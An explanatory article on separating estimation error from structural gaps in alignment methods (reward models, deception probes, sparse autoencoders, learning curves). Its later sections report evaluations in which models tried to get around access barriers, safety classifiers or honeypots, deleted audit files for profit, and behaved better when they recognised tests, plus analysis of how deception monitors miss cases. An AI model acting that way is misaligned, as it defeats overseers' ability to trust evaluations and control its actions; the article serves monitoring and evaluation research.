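# When refining a method cannot close a structural gap in alignment research

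## Poor estimates and wrong targets

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the work consists of fitting statistical models, either to human judgements of an AI system's answers or to the numbers inside the system as it computes those answers. Every fit leaves some error. Researchers usually respond by refining the method, which means adding data, using a larger model or tuning it better while keeping the same aim and assumptions. Refinement works when the error comes from too little data or training, but not when the data and the loss (the number that training reduces) define a quantity other than the target, which is what the researcher wants to know or control. A structural gap is the distance from the target that remains after a specified family of refinements has gone as far as it can.

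Poor estimates and wrong targets both produce disappointing scores. A researcher who mistakes a wrong target for a poor estimate collects more data that cannot help, and one who makes the opposite mistake drops a method that more work would have fixed.

### Three methods and what they are for

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs. In the standard construction, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A language model whose last layer now produces a single number assigns each response a reward, r. Training adjusts the rewards until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible:

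P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that earn high rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model fits annotators' choices, but developers want a measure of how good a response is.

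A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to spot prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the language model, stored the activations from a middle layer, and fitted a classifier to the labels with cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident mistakes most. The linear probe, the simplest kind, takes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the prompt when the result passes a threshold. Probes add little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. The probe is fitted to labels on a training set, but the developer wants to catch attackers in live traffic, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained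 on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites values of 0.96 to 0.999 from earlier work on linear probes for strategic deception. But AUROC can be the wrong target when a monitor must raise few false alarms, as monitors usually must, because it summarises ranking over all possible thresholds and a monitor runs at only one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, that probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

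The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network computes internally. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions d, each with its own strength z:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Most of the strengths are zero for any one input. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard loss as the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Researchers hope that the learned directions will match the features the network actually uses, such as one for legal terminology, but the loss contains no term for those features. They are assuming that a good reconstruction from few directions must use the right ones.

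### Where the error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, supply most of the bookkeeping. Write R(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f on fresh data, and consider four predictors. Let f₀ be the best predictor possible, f₁ the best one within the family that the researcher has chosen (all linear probes, say), f₂ the member of that family with the lowest loss on the training sample, and f₃ the one that training actually returns. Then

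R(f₃) = R(f₀) + [R(f₁) − R(f₀)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)]

The first term, R(f₀), is label noise. If two annotators disagree about the same pair of responses, no predictor can agree with both. The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation, estimation and optimization errors. Bottou and Bousquet average these three errors over the random draw of the training sample.

A change that reduces one of these errors may not affect the others, or may increase them. A larger family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in a sample. More examples lower the estimation error but not the approximation error. According to Bottou and Bousquet, the estimation error usually shrinks at a rate between 1/n and 1/√n for n examples, so ten times the data cuts it by a factor of about three to ten. Longer training lowers only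 the optimization error. When computing time is the main limit, optimizing less precisely and using the time saved to process more examples can even lower the total error.

All four terms take the labels and the loss as given. Because f₀ is defined as the best predictor of the labels, a perfect score means perfect prediction of the labels. Alignment research needs a fifth term, the difference between f₀ and the target.

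| Source of error | How it arises | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Annotators slip or disagree | Several labels per item, clearer instructions |
| Optimization error | Training stops short of the lowest loss on the sample | Longer training, a better optimizer |
| Estimation error | The sample is finite | More data, a smaller family |
| Approximation error | No member of the family matches the best predictor | A larger or different family |
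| Difference between fitted quantity and target | The data and the loss define something else | Other labels, another loss, a further assumption |

The last row, the difference between labels and target, does not always simply add to the others, because errors can partly cancel or compound. It can also leave the score on held-out labels unchanged, whereas the other four all affect that score, even if separating them takes work.

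An SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, so that they could check which ones each SAE recovered, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports, also on synthetic data, that letting an SAE use thirteen active directions per input instead of four cut its reconstruction loss by a factor of about 34, while the share of well-represented true features that it recovered fell from 100% to 11%. Tuning that SAE by its loss would therefore have selected the worst setting for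 recovering features. The true features of real language models are unknown, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude from published comparisons that better scores for sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably bring better results on downstream tasks.

### One wrong answer, or many possible ones

Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982) is the standard account of what a fitting procedure converges to when its assumptions are false. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. White showed that under fairly mild conditions the estimate still converges to a definite value as data accumulate, but that value may be wrong.

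The reason takes a few lines. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters θ that make the observed data most probable. Let m be the true distribution of the data and p(·; θ) the model's version of it. With enough data, choosing the best θ amounts to minimizing

E[log m(data) − log p(data; θ)]

because the part with m in it does not depend on θ. This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the model predicts data that come from m. The estimate therefore converges to the member of the family closest to the truth in that sense, the "pseudo-true" value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls this value the actual target of the procedure under misspecification. Whether it is also the researcher's target is another matter. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, quote White's own warning that the estimator "may or may not be consistent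 for particular parameters of interest", where "consistent" means converging to the right value.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, found this behaviour in direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alignment method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their example has three possible responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Most of the comparisons in the dataset are between the first response and the third. Because the first has the higher reward of the two, training makes it more likely, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. The trained model prefers the first response to the second and earns a lower average reward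 than it did before training. This happens even with unlimited data and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The result of a misspecified fit therefore depends on which responses are compared most often, however much data there is. In this example, a dataset made up mostly of comparisons between the first and second responses would have pushed the parameter the other way.

Non-identification is a different problem, in which two or more answers fit all possible data of the given kind equally well. One harmless example comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Other cases are harmful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same preferences at any sample size, and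 that a spurious feature can then be mistaken for a relevant one. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues define identification as recovering the true directions up to their order and scale. They explain that it can fail when many directions lie close together, as they probably do in language models.

Repeated fits sometimes help distinguish misspecification from non-identification. A misspecified model with a unique best fit gives the same wrong answer each time, while an unidentified one may give different answers with equally good scores. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. That pattern suggests non-identification but does not prove it, since training may instead have got stuck at different poor solutions. Agreement between fits is also weak evidence of identification, because a tie-breaking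 rule in the training procedure can select the same one of many equally good answers every time.

Each problem can also lead to the other. Andrews and colleagues point out that if a researcher drops a doubtful assumption without replacing it, no data can rule out any value of the quantity being estimated. They add that data can set a lower bound on how wrong a model is, but cannot set an upper bound. A bad fit therefore refutes an assumption, but a good fit does not show how close the result is to the target.

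### Length and quality

As a numerical example, suppose annotators give each response a score equal to its quality plus 0.5 times its length, plus random noise. Quality and length are independent, each with mean zero and variance one, and the noise also has variance one. A researcher fits a linear model to these scores, with 100 weights that can represent both quality and length, and uses its output as a measure of quality.

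With n labels, the estimation error of such a model is about 100/n. The model converges to quality plus 0.5 times length, which differs from quality by half the length, and the average square of that difference is 0.5² = 0.25. The estimation error averages out to zero and does not depend on length, so the two parts add:

squared error as a measure of quality = 0.25 + 100/n

| Labels | Squared error against new labels | Squared error against quality | Correlation with quality |
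|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.100 | 0.350 | 0.861 |
| 10,000 | 1.010 | 0.260 | 0.891 |
| 100,000 | 1.001 | 0.251 | 0.894 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.894 |

The first tenfold increase in data yields an improvement of 0.09, and the next yields 0.009. Correlation with quality levels off at 1/√1.25, or 0.894. Multiplying all the scores by 0.8 would lower the error floor from 0.25 to 0.20 but leave the correlation unchanged, because the scores would still rank long answers too high. In the column for new labels, the error falls towards 1, the variance of the noise, so the model looks nearly perfect by that measure.

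In the invented case, the labels correlate with length at 0.447, leaving noise aside. Real reward models show a similar correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.533 between length and the scores of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, and its proposed correction reduced this only to 0.468. A correlation alone does not establish a bias, since longer answers may also be better.

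Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided that difficulty by holding correctness fixed. For each of a set of school mathematics questions, they wrote a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and an incorrect answer, then checked how often five reward models scored each correct answer above the incorrect one. An older model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but did well with the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards verbosity, penalized padding instead. In the invented case, that amounts to changing the weight on length from 0.5 towards −0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 again.

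### Structural for which refinements?

More labels of the same kind cannot bring the error below 0.25, and neither can a larger network trained on them. The researcher can remove this floor by recording the length of each response and subtracting the part of the score that length predicts. This leaves only quality and noise, assuming that quality does not depend on length. The researcher can also remove the floor by hiring annotators who judge quality alone. If their scores are as noisy as the old ones, the error from n labels is 100/n. Then 400 labels give an error of 0.25, the same as an unlimited supply of the old labels, and 1,000 give an error of 0.10.

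A claim that a gap is structural is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which refinements cannot close the gap. In the DPO example, no number of comparisons can close the gap, but Gopalan and colleagues reduce the problem by adding auxiliary variables to the loss, which in effect widens the family of rewards that the method can express.

Probes for deception raise a similar question. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved a single all-purpose probe by 0.032 in AUROC, whereas choosing a separate probe for each type of deception improved AUROC by 0.108. The 0.076 difference is a rough estimate of how much AUROC a researcher loses by using one probe for everything. It probably overstates the advantage of specialized probes, because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that the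 gain is achievable when the type is known beforehand.

Evaluation data can have the same kind of limit as training data. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward while training a small language model. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. These side effects did not appear in the runs without the penalty. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or overshot, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set. Refining the audit set by making it larger or more careful would therefore not have helped. Evaluators can separate the outcomes if they include responses the model writes after training on the corrected reward and track several features besides length.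 Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to certify success.

This suggests an order of work for a team facing a persistent error. The team first states its target and the largest error its purpose allows. In the length example, a team that can tolerate a squared error of 0.30 needs only 2,000 of the biased labels and has no reason to worry about the structural gap, but a team that needs 0.10 will never reach it with those labels. The team then measures how its error against the target changes as data or computing power grows, which in the length example requires at least a small set of independent judgements of quality. If the error levels off above the permitted amount, the team checks whether the fault is in the labels, the model family, the training or the evaluation. It decides whether to go on refining,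 change the data or the assumptions, or stop only after locating the fault. In the length example, a team that skipped these steps and relied on the score on held-out labels would buy another 90,000 labels and reduce its error from 0.260 to 0.251.

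## Fixing the target and the accuracy required

The hard part of stating a target is keeping the method out of it. A team whose target is "raise the probe's AUROC" has already assumed that this test-set score tracks what it wants. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) objected to the same habit in sociology, where researchers often define their goal as a regression coefficient. They want researchers to define the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to learn, in words that would make sense even if nobody had fitted a model.

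Lundberg and colleagues define the target as a quantity for each unit and the population of units to which it applies. For a monitor that looks for deception, the unit might be one conversation, the quantity whether the AI system misled the user about its own actions, and the population every conversation on a service next month. Lundberg and colleagues then ask what can be learned from the available data, and under which assumptions that would answer the original question. They turn last to estimation, the only step that refinement improves. If the labelled examples come from a model that researchers instructed to lie, the team is assuming that instructed lies resemble spontaneous ones, and tuning the probe does not make that assumption more likely to be true.

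The team also needs to write down which decision the measurement will serve, since an error is large or small only in relation to some use. That decision determines the tolerance, which is the largest error at which the method still serves its purpose, and the smallest gain that matters, which is the smallest improvement that would change the decision. The team should write down both numbers before the results come in, because afterwards it is tempting to set them at whatever the method achieved.

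### A monitor with 1,000 readings to spend

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are deceptive. A detector scores every conversation, and staff read the 1,000 with the highest scores. The company will rely on this monitor only if staff see at least 90 of the 100, so its tolerance is ten missed cases. Those 90 take up 90 of the readings and leave 910 for false alarms, out of 999,900 ordinary conversations:

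largest false-positive rate = 910 / 999,900 ≈ 0.091%

That is a strict requirement. The AgentDecept probe caught 18.9% of falsifying runs when it flagged 1% of neutral turns. A monitor that performed similarly here would flag 1% of ordinary conversations, producing about 10,000 false alarms, ten times what staff can read, and would still miss most of the deception.

AUROC says little about whether a detector meets the requirement. At 0.97, the average deceptive conversation ranks below 3% of the ordinary ones, which is about 30,000 conversations. At 0.98 it ranks below about 20,000. Staff stop at 1,000, so what they find depends on how the deceptive conversations are spread around that average. A common simplification is that the scores of ordinary and deceptive conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then

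d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. This gives 2.66 for an AUROC of 0.97 and 2.90 for 0.98. To leave only about 0.1% of ordinary conversations above it, the cut-off has to sit 3.1 standard deviations above their centre, so more than half of the deceptive conversations fall short of it in both cases.

| Detector | AUROC | Deceptive conversations among the 1,000 read |
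|---|---|---|
| Equal bell curves | 0.97 | 33 |
| Equal bell curves | 0.98 | 42 |
| Equal bell curves | 0.9991 | 90 |
| 90 cases at the very top, the other 10 below 30% of ordinary conversations | 0.97 | 90 |
| Every case below 2% of ordinary conversations | 0.98 | 0 |

The last two rows do not depend on bell curves. A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can meet the requirement while one with 0.98 finds nothing. The team should therefore compare detectors by how many cases they catch within the reading budget. This comparison requires a large test set. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.091%, the team would need about 3,300 ordinary conversations with no false alarms, and more conversations if it expects a few false alarms.

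The rate of one case in 10,000 is invented, but developers report similar rates in their system cards, which describe a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the new model, and its monitor flagged 34 (0.063%) as seriously misaligned. Both figures count what a monitor flagged, so the true rates may differ. OpenAI adds that its highest severity level has only been triggered by mistake or by synthetic tests, as one would expect if the behavior it is meant to detect almost never happens.

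### Gains too small to matter

Going from 33 cases to 42 doesn't help a company that needs 90. But if the company is going to run one of the two detectors anyway, nine more cases a day may be well worth having. So the smallest gain that matters depends on which decision the company is making. Suppose switching detectors takes enough staff time that the company would do it only for at least five more cases per 100.

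The researcher needs an equivalence test here, a method the psychologist Daniël Lakens has done much to popularize. It checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether the gain differs from zero. The researcher fixes two bounds in advance, in this case −5 and +5 cases per 100, and runs a one-sided test against each. In practice, this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the bounds.

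Suppose the team tries both detectors on 1,000 conversations known to be deceptive, with thresholds set to stay within the reading budget. The new detector catches 40 that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught. The gain is 2 per 100, with an interval from about 0.7 to 3.3. The improvement is statistically significant but too small to justify the switch.

With only 100 test conversations and the same proportions, the interval runs from about −2 to 6. These data leave open a gain of more than five, so the team needs more test conversations before it can draw a conclusion. A team that looked only at significance might report that the new detector brought no improvement and drop it. The equivalence bounds must be set before anyone sees the interval, because a researcher who picks them afterward can make almost any two methods count as equivalent.

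### Would success on the proxy change anyone's mind?

A monitoring team can collect examples of the behaviour it wants to catch, but researchers who want methods that will work on future models cannot test those models yet. They use a proxy task instead, which is a measurable task that tracks progress towards the real goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers choose a proxy task by asking whether succeeding at it would make them believe they had made progress on the real goal. If it would not, they look for another task.

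They apply the test to their own work on SAEs, which they have since given lower priority. They had tracked progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but in hindsight they could not say how low the error needed to be or what lowering it would let them do. They prefer the example of an exercise in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and a second group, not told the goal, tries to find it. Success would be a reason to think researchers can uncover hidden goals, at least the kind that people plant.

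The obvious objection to fixing a target is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it no longer tracks the goal.

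This answers the objection only in part. A simple probe's first success on a benchmark is informative, but an equal score after fifty rounds of tuning on that benchmark may mean only that the probe fits the benchmark's quirks. Researchers should therefore ask throughout the project whether success would change their minds, given how they reached it. The objection doesn't justify doing without proxy tasks, since reconstruction error is also a proxy.

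One safeguard is a test that plays no part in the tuning. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra. In one, an agent doing office work meets a barrier, such as an access error, that it should not try to get around. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%. Training cannot have fitted Astra to those particular scenarios, but a model may still recognize that it is being tested.

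### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Google DeepMind's brief account of the best-known example, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, because the model recognized the tests and behaved well to pass them. In that account, the rate returned to roughly 8% once researchers suppressed this recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives a more complicated account.

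The 0% comes from 100 invented scenarios called honeypots, which give a model acting as an agent a chance to profit from wrongdoing. In one, it could delete audit files linking its vendor recommendations to payments it had received. The scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any, and in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

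Anthropic's researchers then picked 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent testing or fiction. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as a prompt announcing a real scenario from one announcing a fictional scenario. The researchers pushed the activations away from one direction at a time while the model worked through the honeypots. Every intervention made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was either zero or between 1% and 5%. Pushing along ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the activations alone does not explain the rise.

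The 8% is thus the highest result from a set of interventions, not an estimate of the model's true rate. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any intervention, but a difference of two or three points on 100 prompts could easily be chance. Other scenarios give better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had really improved. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, it mentioned testing every time, and suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and suppression left misaligned actions at zero. Anthropic concludes that recognition explains "a portion, but not all" of the improvement on certain tests, and its data support that better than the shorter version of the claim.

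The results also give little support to the idea that the model was trying to pass the test. Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to fool the evaluators, and suspects that noticing a test simply makes ethical principles more salient. When Anthropic suppressed this recognition, the model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic could not rule out two more mundane explanations, that the chosen directions also carried information about ethics or that the intervention impaired the model's reasoning.

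If the target is how often a model misbehaves in real use, the original honeypots had a structural gap, because more scenarios of the same kind would only have given a more precise rate for situations the model takes to be tests. Even without that gap, finding no misbehavior in 100 scenarios rules out only rates above about 3%, and the monitor in the earlier example has to deal with a rate of 0.01%.

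### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Developers now report regularly on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for it in the model's activations as well as its words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal readings suggested such awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In June Anthropic called the rates in Claude Mythos 5 significant and noted that the model did not always verbalise its awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the November figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 43% of audit transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. That figure covers only transcripts in which a judge model linked the recognition to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates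 how much the recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction.

GPT-6 Astra also scored zero, much as Sonnet 4.5 did. OpenAI planted honeypots around very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this does not show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In separate tests, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo therefore treats the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as weak evidence either way.

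OpenAI tried to measure the effect in its replayed coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer after excluding tasks where either model mentioned an evaluation. This is reassuring about the comparison between the two models, but the exclusion can miss tasks where a model recognized an evaluation without saying so.

The rates do not always rise from one model to the next. Forkast, an online news outlet, reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In the Astra card, Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 is 27.7%, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the version, tests and settings used.

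The effect on behaviour also varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

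Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in production, the opposite of what the Sonnet case would suggest. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's real objective moved the scores substantially in one direction, and naming a false one moved them substantially in the other. A team therefore cannot correct a test result by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use. It has to compare test and production behaviour on similar decisions, as OpenAI has begun to do.

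## What learning curves and effect sizes can show

A learning curve plots a method's error against the data, computing power or model size that went into it. Most teams already have some of the runs they need to draw one, which makes it cheap evidence on whether a gap is structural. Researchers usually fit the formula

E(N) = E∞ + A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of training examples, A and α describe how fast the avoidable part of the error shrinks, and E∞ is the floor that the error approaches as N grows without limit. The error in the length example, 0.25 + 100/n, was a curve of this kind, with a floor of 0.25, A = 100 and α = 1.

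The formula suggests that if E∞ is above the tolerance, increasing N cannot bring the error within it. This applies only to the refinement on the horizontal axis, so if more data cannot lower the error below a floor, better labels or a larger network still might. The vertical axis also has to measure error against the target, because the curve for new labels in the length example did not show the 0.25.

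### Two curves through the same points

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.28 after training on 100 examples and 0.10 after training on 10,000. The curve 0.08 + 2·N^(−0.5) passes through both points, and so does 0.784·N^(−0.224), a power law with no floor.

| Training examples | Curve with a floor of 0.08 | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.143 | 0.167 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
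| 100,000 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 0.036 |

If the tolerance is 0.05, the pure power law predicts that about 220,000 examples will be enough, while the other curve predicts that no number will. A run with 1,000 examples can tell the two curves apart, because their predictions differ there by 0.024, almost as much as at 100,000. But with only 500 test items, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.016, so a difference of 0.024 could easily be chance. With 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.005, which is small enough to show the difference. The team should also repeat each run with different random seeds, since training itself varies.

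The same problem has limited research on SAEs. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to 844 published SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 language models, using the number of learned directions (the width) in place of N. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, so the researchers could estimate a floor at just six layers. They assumed no floor at the others, which they note understates α wherever one exists.

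### An interval for the floor

With three equally spaced sizes, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the floor can be worked out by hand. Each tenfold increase in N divides the error above the floor by the same factor, so (E₁ − E∞)/(E₂ − E∞) = (E₂ − E∞)/(E₃ − E∞), which gives

E∞ = (E₁E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂)

Errors of 0.28, 0.143 and 0.10 give an estimated floor of 0.08. If the middle measurement is off by 0.01 in either direction, the estimate moves to 0.062 or 0.090. The same change in the last measurement moves it to about 0.06 or 0.10. An estimate this sensitive needs an interval around it before anyone bases a decision on it.

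*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workable procedure for estimating the error floor from more than three data sizes, and applies it to six sizes with three random seeds each. The researchers try 400 candidate floors, subtracting each from all the measured errors. If a candidate is right, the logarithms of the remainders lie on a straight line against log N. They keep the candidate with the smallest misfit, giving more weight to sizes where results vary less between seeds. To get intervals, they draw sizes and seeds at random with replacement and refit the curve, 1,000 times in all, then take the middle 95% of the refitted values.

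The bootstrap has trouble with learning curves because the model sizes are few and deliberately chosen. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) notes that a resample that omits the largest models loses the main constraint on that end of the curve, which makes the intervals too wide. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) avoids this by keeping every size and randomly flipping the signs of the differences between the measurements and the fitted curve before refitting. Neither version works with very few points. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a bootstrap from three points "essentially degenerate". The problem is worse for a curve with a floor, because its three parameters fit three points exactly. This leaves no differences to flip, so the interval has zero width however noisy the data are.

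Even a good bootstrap can miss some of the uncertainty, because very different curves may fit the same points almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied the formulas that developers use to predict the loss of large language models. On artificial data, they found two curves whose misfit was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the training range, these curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. They then looked for curves that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's curve, and the corresponding factors ranged from 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from the standard procedure missing the best fit by 2% to 180%.

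Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits, and a team can do the same for E∞. The range shows whether the estimated floor depends on the data or on which near-optimal fit the software returned. It isn't a confidence interval, because someone has to choose how close to optimal a fit must be to count. If the whole range lies above the tolerance, the team has a case against collecting more of the same data. If the range includes values on both sides of the tolerance, the team needs more sizes or more seeds to tell whether the floor is above it. All of these methods assume that the formula still holds beyond the largest run.

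### The noise ceiling

Label noise, a model family that is too narrow, and a wrong target can all contribute to E∞. Label noise is the easiest of these to estimate, because researchers can label the same items more than once and measure how much the labels disagree. That disagreement sets the noise ceiling, which is the best score any predictor could get.

Suppose that for every pair of responses an annotator picks the more popular one with probability p, independently of other annotators. Two annotators agree when both pick it or neither does, so

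agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites annotator agreement of 73% for general instruction-following tasks. Solving for p, the probability that an annotator prefers the more popular response, gives (1 + √0.46)/2, or about 84%. The best possible predictor always predicts the more popular response, so it matches a single annotator's label about 84% of the time. For summarization, where the cited agreement is 76%, the maximum is about 86%.

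The 84% is an upper limit, because p surely varies from pair to pair. At the other extreme, annotators might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but the best predictor would also score only 73%. The true ceiling lies between these figures, and locating it requires several labels per pair. The ceiling also depends on how the test is scored. If p were 84% for every pair, a perfect predictor would match the majority vote of five annotators about 97% of the time. A reward model with 84% accuracy would then have no room to improve on a test that uses single labels, but could gain about 13 points on one that uses panels of five.

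A model can beat the average human's score without cheating, so that score is not a ceiling, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. In the example, one annotator matches another 73% of the time, while a model that always picks the most popular choice reaches 84%. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated designs, an average designer scores 0.741, and a model that was right on every clear-cut pair and guessed on the divided ones would score 0.767. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 0.78 as a sign that test answers have leaked into training.

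The ceiling on how well a metric can predict listeners' preferences depends on the recordings. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) puts it at 0.887 for recordings with many audible flaws and 0.764 for clean commercial speech. When a fifteen-person panel judging the clean speech was randomly split in half, the two halves' majority verdicts agreed only 53% of the time. The ceiling may therefore fall as speech systems improve, so a metric whose score stays flat may be getting closer to it.

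Noise in the data does not always explain a weak result. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe a street looks correlated with people's ratings at only 0.262. The raters disagreed a great deal, but even with that disagreement a correlation of 0.737 was possible, and the model reached about 35% of it.

### Disagreement that is not noise

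The derivation treats an annotator who departs from the popular choice as mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on two datasets of human comparisons with every annotator's individual labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

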